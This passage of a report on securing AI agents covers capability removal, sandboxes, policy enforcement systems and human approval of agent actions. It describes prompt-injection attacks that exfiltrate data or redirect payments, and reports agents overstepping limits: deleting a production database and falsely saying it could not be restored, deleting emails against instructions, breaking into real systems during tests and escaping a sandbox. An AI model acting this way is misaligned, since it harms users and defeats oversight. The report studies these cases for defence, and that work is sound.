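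Among reports that gave the outcome, the damage was beyond recovery in 40%, took substantial work to repair in 29% and was easy to undo in 31%. These shares may not hold for unreported cases, since people are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. The study is good evidence of how agents damage files, but it provides no evidence of how often they do so, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

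Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a filesystem that holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back a step. A snapshot can't undo the agent reading a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project.

The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it took the damage for normal behaviour. In one of them, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude accepted as an ordinary part of deployment. The changes were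 still in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them, but the test included no human users, so it doesn't show whether they would have.

These projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a real project, the user might have to review hundreds of changes at once, which would be much like reading the bicycle shop's log. YoloFS did not noticeably reduce Claude Code's usefulness, at least on simple work. In 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. It also needed the user's permission less than half as often with YoloFS.

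### Which capability to remove

Leaks can't be reversed, so they have to be prevented. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a way to decide which capabilities to remove. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can make it fetch private data and send it out.

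Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a bank balance. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

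The decorator's email agent has all three, so it can read the stranger's planted line about her bank statements, find the statements in her mailbox and send them out. Meta works through nearly the same attack, and the table shows its three solutions, adapted to her case.

| Element removed | Change to the agent | What the planted instruction can still do | What the decorator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
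| Untrusted content | It opens messages only from known senders | Nothing, unless it arrives from a known sender's account | Help with enquiries from new clients |
| Private data | It works in a separate mailbox for enquiries, with no statements or old correspondence | Send out what is in that mailbox | Replies that draw on past jobs |
| External communication | It can write drafts, but cannot send them or open web addresses | Leave a message in the drafts folder | Replies that go out while she is up a ladder |

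The last row has to cover web addresses as well as email. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. The drafts also need her attention, because she could send a bad one without reading it. Meta's alternative is to let the agent send messages only to trusted recipients. This doesn't need her attention at run time, but it does require a well-chosen list.

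The rule does not cover every way an agent can do damage. The PocketOS agent seems to have complied with it, since it could reach sensitive systems and change them but neither company mentions any hostile content. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule treats untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe, although an agent with no access to private data can still do damage if an attacker tells it what to change.

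The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents work together. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. Only the email agent read suppliers' messages, and it could not make payments. Each agent followed the rule, but the team as a whole broke it because the agents passed text to one another. To simulate an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice containing a planted note about a new bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinating agent, and in seven of those it changed the supplier's bank details.

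Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contained no language model and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each invoice. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The experiment involved one team and one malicious email, and the fix works because an invoice can be reduced to a few fixed fields. It would not work for an agent that has to summarize a customer's complaint, because that agent has to read the complaint itself.

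### Measured gains and losses

Alhindi tested least privilege itself on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a simulated task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data it reads. AgentDojo scores whether the agent completes the task and whether the attack succeeds. Alhindi ran the banking and workplace-chat tasks three times each with gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The agent could use every tool in one arrangement, while in the other the operating system blocked any tool that the task did not need.

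| Outcome | Every tool | Only the tools the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (249 cases) | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed with no attack (37 tasks) | 68% | 58% |

The fall in successful attacks is large and consistent across runs. Neither loss in completed tasks is statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the ten-point drop could still be real. The set-up may have caused part of that drop, because the model still saw the full list of tools and sometimes tried to use one that it could not.

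Every attack that succeeded used only tools that the user's task required. About half sent money to the attacker with the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Removing tools can't prevent those attacks, so the owner needs to limit who may receive the money. The 7% is also a best case, because Alhindi took each tool list from the benchmark's model solution. An owner who doesn't know the task in advance would have to allow more tools.

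*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) covers a more realistic arrangement, in which a language model picks the tools for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted. With this filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 46% without a defence. The filter did not noticeably reduce the agent's ability to complete harmless tasks. It completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it.

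Shavit also tested tighter control by checking each action against a plan that fixed some of its details and the order of steps. The attack success rate fell to 3.3%, but the check flagged at least one action in 40% of harmless tasks. Much of this disruption was avoidable. When Shavit let the agent freely read the user's own mail, calendar and files, and checked only web reading and actions that changed or sent something, no additional attacks reached their harmful step. An agent can therefore keep broad read access at little risk if its ways of writing and sending are well controlled.

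Shavit's figures for the stricter checks come from replaying old logs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and assume that a blocked agent would not have found another way. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 under either of two permission systems, but this is weak evidence that the restrictions helped if the model would have resisted the attacks anyway. AgentDojo's standard attacks may be too easy for newer models.

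A model's greater capability is a poor reason to give it more tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with real tools against carefully crafted attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded in 91% of cases with one agent design and 79% with another, and the more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate.

All these benchmarks measure attacks. No controlled study of accidents like the one at PocketOS compares agents that hold a dangerous credential with agents that do not. The evidence on accidents consists of case reports and the fact that an agent cannot use a password it cannot obtain.

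### The objection that removal defeats the purpose

People give agents tools to get work done, so developers feel a conflict when they restrict those tools for safety. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building an agent product. They found that the teams often reduced risk by limiting the features that made the product an agent, such as its freedom to choose tools or adapt its plan. One developer had replaced an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one interviewee said. Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between safety measures and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned extra engineering work.

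The interviews show that the people making these decisions see a real trade-off, but not how large it is. All 35 interviewees worked for one company and had already dealt with such risks, and nobody measured how much usefulness their products lost or how much safety they gained. The AgentDojo results suggest that the loss of usefulness can be small, from nothing to about ten points, when the tools match the task. But benchmark tasks are known in advance, while the owner of a general assistant has to choose between granting access that most tasks won't need and interrupting the work whenever a task needs more.

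Restrictions that are too tight can also lead users to switch them off. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user switched off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. CDC's condition that a good engineering control should not make the work harder applies to these restrictions too.

The objection is therefore strongest for agents with broad, changeable jobs. The bicycle shop's agent, which answers questions about stock, loses nothing if the owner makes its database access read-only. The decorator may want her agent to use old correspondence to answer new clients while she is at work, which requires all three parts of the trifecta. She has to give up part of that job or accept some checking.

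Making actions reversible eases the conflict because the agent keeps its tools. A team at IBM tried to ensure that "whatever the agent does can be undone", one of its developers told Lee and colleagues. That developer and one other said this is not possible for every action. A team has to decide about the exceptions before the agent starts work.

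## How well do sandboxes and other enforced limits hold?

An enforced limit lets an AI agent keep its tools but restricts what they can reach or do. Something outside the model applies the restriction, such as the operating system or a program that checks each tool call against fixed rules. This makes it an engineering control, which works without anyone watching the agent. But someone has to decide where to set the limit, and the agent can use whatever that person leaves open.

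### Three ways to isolate an agent

Anthropic isolates Claude differently in each of three products. Claude Code runs on the user's computer inside an operating-system sandbox. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandbox is a set of rules that determines which of these requests succeed.

Suppose the bicycle shop's web developer asks Claude Code to repair the checkout page. The sandbox lets the agent read files across the computer but change only those in the project folder, and it blocks any network connection the developer has not allowed. The same rules cover any script the agent writes and runs, so it cannot get around a blocked tool by using another, as agents did in many of Zhong and colleagues' reports. The agent can still read private files, so the sandbox relies on the network block to keep their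 contents on the computer.

Claude Code originally asked permission for every file change, command and network connection. The sandbox cut these permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful actions. A separate program decides whether the sandbox's restrictions apply to each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can exempt a command from them.

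Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The only files it contains from the real computer are those in the folder the user chooses to share and in Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork can also make a shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. If the decorator shared her invoices with deletions blocked, an agent could still mistakenly fill an invoice with nonsense, but it could not delete the file.

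In the first version of Cowork, the software that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved that software out because any fault in the virtual machine made the whole product unusable. The agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic says the move had little effect on security.

When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it uses a container, a closed-off environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The agent has no connection to the user's files, so it cannot damage the user's computer, but it also cannot do work there, such as tidying the decorator's invoice folder.

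An agent that needs the internet also needs a network allowlist, a list of the only destinations it may contact. Everything the agent sends out passes through a proxy, a program that blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. Cowork's list includes Anthropic's servers, since the product cannot work without them.

Limits like these matter most when an attack looks like an ordinary request. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no sign of an attack. A closed network would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it.

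### Rules that code checks

A sandbox restricts access to files and network destinations, so it cannot block improper emails while allowing proper ones. For an agent that sends email, developers can instead write rules for its tool calls. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

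The decorator asks her agent to find a client's address in her last email and send the client a reminder about tomorrow's visit. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a similar example.

1. A "privileged" model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
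2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value calculated from the email inherits the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags. The address came from an email, so the rule can require that it already be in her contacts, or ask her to approve it.

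A planted instruction in the email cannot change the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instruction can only change the value that the quarantined model returns. An attacker could still substitute another address, so CaMeL needs the tags and rules as well as the two models.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (*KAIROS*, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks and planted instructions that Alhindi used. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 82.7% to 38.0%. The researchers built a rival system, KAIROS, so they had a stake in the comparison.

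Some of the lost work occurs because CaMeL requires a complete, correctly written program. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL stopped an attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before ending the run with a message. Models that write valid programs more reliably should lose less work this way.

Better programming will not help when the steps are in untrusted content. If the shop owner asks an agent to follow a supplier's emailed instructions for returning a faulty pump, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies such tasks as unsolvable by two-model designs. Hempel and colleagues also ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions. In ordinary use, CaMeL could have completed some of the lost tasks by asking the user, but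 that would have shifted some of the human attention from set-up back to run time.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a later system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before the agent acts, a monitor checks the action against rules in Datalog, a language for logical queries. One rule reads:

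`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

The rule blocks an action if it sends something to an outsider, may have been influenced by untrusted content, and may draw on sensitive data. An event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event. Labels for sensitive data spread in the same way. The rule turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a check on each message, so the agent can have all three capabilities but cannot combine them in one action.

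With this kind of tracking, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE probably blocks some legitimate work because it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on the model's next action. One untrusted web page early in a session can therefore cause FORGE to mark every later message as tainted, even those unrelated to the page.

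The table compares the systems on AgentDojo. FORGE's figures are not directly comparable with the others because its tests started from a baseline in which the agent also got a reminder of the user's request.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Harmless tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
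| FORGE | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing whatever its rules cannot approve | 47.0% → about 3% | 82.7% → 42.7% |
| KAIROS, with a second model judging those cases | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

KAIROS holds doubtful actions in a staging area while the agent keeps working, then releases or discards them. Its two rows in the table suggest that fixed rules alone fail to approve about half of ordinary work, and that having an AI reviewer judge the doubtful cases recovers that half. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but a difference of more than 40 points is too large to be noise.

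Even a simple rule can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) limited a banking agent to payees already on a list. Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list didn't reduce the number of successful attacks, because no attack succeeded against either of the two models tested even without it. A business that often pays new suppliers would have to keep updating the list.

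Enforced rules do not always make agents less useful. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer-service work, where agents must follow long company policies on refunds and cancellations. With FORGE, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then correct the mistake before it reaches a customer.

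### Instructions that nothing enforces

Written instructions are much easier to set up than any of these systems, since the owner only has to type a sentence, and the agent usually complies. Palumbo and colleagues compared such an instruction with enforced rules by having an agent summarize a document that contained a planted demand for top-secret files. The agent sent the files to the attacker in all five trials when it was told in writing not to leak data. It never sent them with FORGE's rules in place, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, cannot show how often instructions fail in general. But the model and the attack were the same each time, so the difference is due to the enforcement.

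Instructions can also fail when nobody is attacking. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and got it back.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had write access to the live database throughout. Replit responded with an enforced limit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. A command the agent issues during development should then not reach the live data, even if the agent ignores or misinterprets the freeze. Fortune (2025) also reports a new planning-only mode, which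 lets users discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting messages when Yue connected it to her real one. The orders to stop that she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer it was working on (Krebs on Security, 2026).

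LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", which condenses a long session and can lose an instruction given only in conversation. A large inbox makes compaction more likely. If the failure depended on inbox size, the test inbox could not have revealed it. Read-only access would have prevented deletions in both inboxes and still let the agent suggest them, which was all Yue had asked for.

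In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from the case that an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. Yue noticed the problem and tried to stop the agent, but her order to stop was also an instruction rather than an enforced limit.

An agent can also do harm while trying to follow instructions. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and tried to move the files there, destroying them one by one. An instruction not to delete anything might have made no difference, because the agent treated the operation as a move.

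Instructions are still useful where no one can write a precise rule. The shop owner can tell the agent to be polite to customers, but the database cannot check for politeness. Instructions work better for preferences than for actions that must not go wrong.

### Limits that failed

Enforced limits fail too, usually because their designers make a false assumption. Cowork's allowlist let traffic through to Anthropic's servers on the assumption that an approved destination was safe, but other people can have accounts there. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could cause Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The proxy worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

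Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that belong to the user's own session. It now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that destination. For example, if the bicycle shop lets its agent visit a file-sharing site to download a supplier's catalogue, the agent may also be able to upload the customer list there.

Other failures occurred because a safeguard came too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, the program loaded a project's settings at start-up, and a stranger could have put commands in those settings. Its developers had assumed that settings already on the user's computer were safe to read. Even a user who was about to answer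 "no" had no protection. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it loads a project's settings.

The most serious failures happened while Anthropic was testing its own models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, left the connection open. Several models reached the internet and broke into real organizations' systems. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software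 that ran on 15 real systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. It later found a fourth incident, from January. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the open connection before the review, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the intrusions. These figures do not give a failure rate for the isolation, because Anthropic does not say how many runs had an open connection.

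In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

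These findings make the missing limit more important, because nobody could rely on the models to stop themselves. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating with access to the transcripts and staff.

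The instructions were flawed because they stated that there was no internet access instead of forbidding the model to use it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet". Such wording can matter. When researchers added clues to the Opus 4.7 run indicating that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An instruction can therefore reduce the harm from an open connection, but only isolation can rule it out.

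Isolation can also break. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about, so even a correct set-up might not have stopped them. Anthropic reports that long-established isolation software held up in its products while the proxy its engineers had written themselves failed, so it advises developers to rely on well-tested components. Developers may also need a second barrier in case the first has an undiscovered flaw, as it did in the OpenAI case.

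### The attention these limits require

Except for OpenAI's sealed environment, the failures came from mistakes in setting up the limits or in the assumptions behind them. The limits didn't require users to watch the agent work, so users were not in a good position to notice when a limit was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A mistake in that configuration could affect every run until somebody checked it.

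Rules in code can go wrong in the same way. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into code that checks tool calls, and tested the result on two models. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, one planted calendar event got through with both models because the coded rule was weaker than the written policy. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. In the banking tasks, attackers could still redirect payments to people already on the payee list. The software applied its rules correctly in all these cases, but the rules did not cover what the attacker wanted.

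Writing better rules takes expertise that most users lack. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users control what an agent may do. Of the twelve that tried to spare users the work of writing rules, five enforced the rules with predictable code and two expressed them in a precise formal language, but none did both. FORGE lets a developer have a language model translate a plain sentence into code, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a condition, so somebody still has to compare the code with the sentence.

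Isolation can also make problems harder to see. Many companies run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. This software cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the barrier that contains the agent also blocks outside monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of what happened afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts such an agent has to arrange for someone to read those records, or accept that it may learn of a problem late.

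Testing a limit before relying on it is the most direct way to find mistakes. Anthropic now wants its partners to confirm that a test environment is sealed before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic's checks of its recent internal tests found that models had used misconfigurations in several sandboxes, though none had led to damage outside the sandboxes. This testing takes skilled people's time, but they can do it before the agent starts and repeat it whenever the environment changes.

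## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

Some actions can't be blocked because the agent needs them to do its job, and often nobody can write a rule that separates the good ones from the bad. The usual answer is to ask a person. A permission prompt appears just before the agent acts, when a refusal still prevents the harm, but it works only if the person recognizes the dangerous request among the harmless ones. Two studies from 2026 measured how often people do. People refused about 14% of dangerous commands in one study, and about 60% of the actions that nobody had asked the agent to take in the other.

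### Why attention fades

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. Psychologists began to study it because radar operators on British aircraft in the Second World War missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

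In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step each second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for two hours without a break, some for one hour, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute rest in between.

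The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A rest after 30 minutes fully restored accuracy. Later experiments with other tasks showed the same pattern, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

Telling people to concentrate did not help. Mackworth warned one group to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but they did no better. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved performance, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this to the interruption, which worked much like a rest break, rather than to the encouragement. Feedback on performance also reduced the decline. Permission prompts seldom provide feedback, because an owner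 who approves a bad deletion may not find out for weeks.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a watch. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from a harmless event, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. Sensitivity, written d′, depends on two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

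For a permission prompt, the hit rate is the share of dangerous actions the person refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they refuse. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person refuses dangerous and harmless actions at the same rate.

In many of the experiments that Klein and Feltmate review, watchers became more reluctant to report a signal, with no measured loss in their ability to detect one. They add that people may also stop paying attention for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from either reluctance or a loss of sensitivity. Reluctance alone is enough to make permission prompts fail, because a user who can still recognize a dangerous command, but has come to expect harmless ones, will approve more of the dangerous ones.

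People detect fewer signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, according to the National Academies. An agent that asks about every small step may therefore make its user worse at judging the important ones.

A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. In this respect it is more like an X-ray image of a suitcase than Mackworth's pointer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, where the signal soon disappears, from screening, where the searcher decides when to move on.

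Screeners are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose four-fold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

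Much rarer targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one in a thousand of an agent's requests is dangerous, its user is looking for something about as rare as the items players usually missed.

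People may miss rare targets partly because they nearly always answer "nothing here" and get into the habit of giving that answer too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases, so that the searcher keeps finding some, did not improve sensitivity over screening everything twice.

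People also respond less to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In one experiment covered by *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain-imaging study, links habituation to the general tendency of nerve cells to respond less to a repeated stimulus.

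Some of that drop is sensible, because nobody needs 15 seconds to reread the same text. Permission prompts are a harder case because the box and its buttons look the same each time, but the command inside is different.

People also check a system less when it is usually right. In a 2010 review of research on this kind of complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it affects experts as well as beginners and arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Answering email while an agent works is one such task.

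In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply such findings to AI agents. They return to an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper based on other people's research, most of it on other kinds of automation. Finding out how much these effects matter for permission prompts requires studying people who answer them.

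### What people do with permission prompts

The largest record of these approvals comes from Claude Code, which in manual mode asks before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize permission prompts less as they answer more of them.

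But a high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that anyone became less careful either, because the models, the users and the kinds of command that trigger a prompt may all have changed. Users refuse far more often when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

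The number of people who have turned off some prompts is better evidence that users find them tiresome. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because the program can delete files or run other commands.

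Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has in effect stopped reviewing commands, compared with about half if they are shares of rule-writers.

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had used it or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Any measurement of how well people answer prompts leaves out these sessions, because users may never see a prompt in them.

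Developers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

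In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, provided the prompt makes clear what the action will do.

Often it does not. Of the 105 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to users, 80 involved automatic approval, as when users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. (A report could belong to both groups.)

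Even careful readers can miss a dangerous action, because the approval prompt may not show what the command will do. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested approval for a dense shell script. The prompt included an option never to ask again about the editing command the script used.

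The reports show how approval fails but not how many accidents it prevented, because a user who refuses a bad command has no accident to report.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Researchers can measure how often people catch a dangerous action only if they know in advance which action is dangerous, so Anthropic planted one in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

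Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. With this many testers, chance alone could shift the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its AI reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%).

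Testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The AI reviewer's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits the research on vigilance and habituation, but it explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have been used to approving prompts in their daily work, while others may not have understood the command or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

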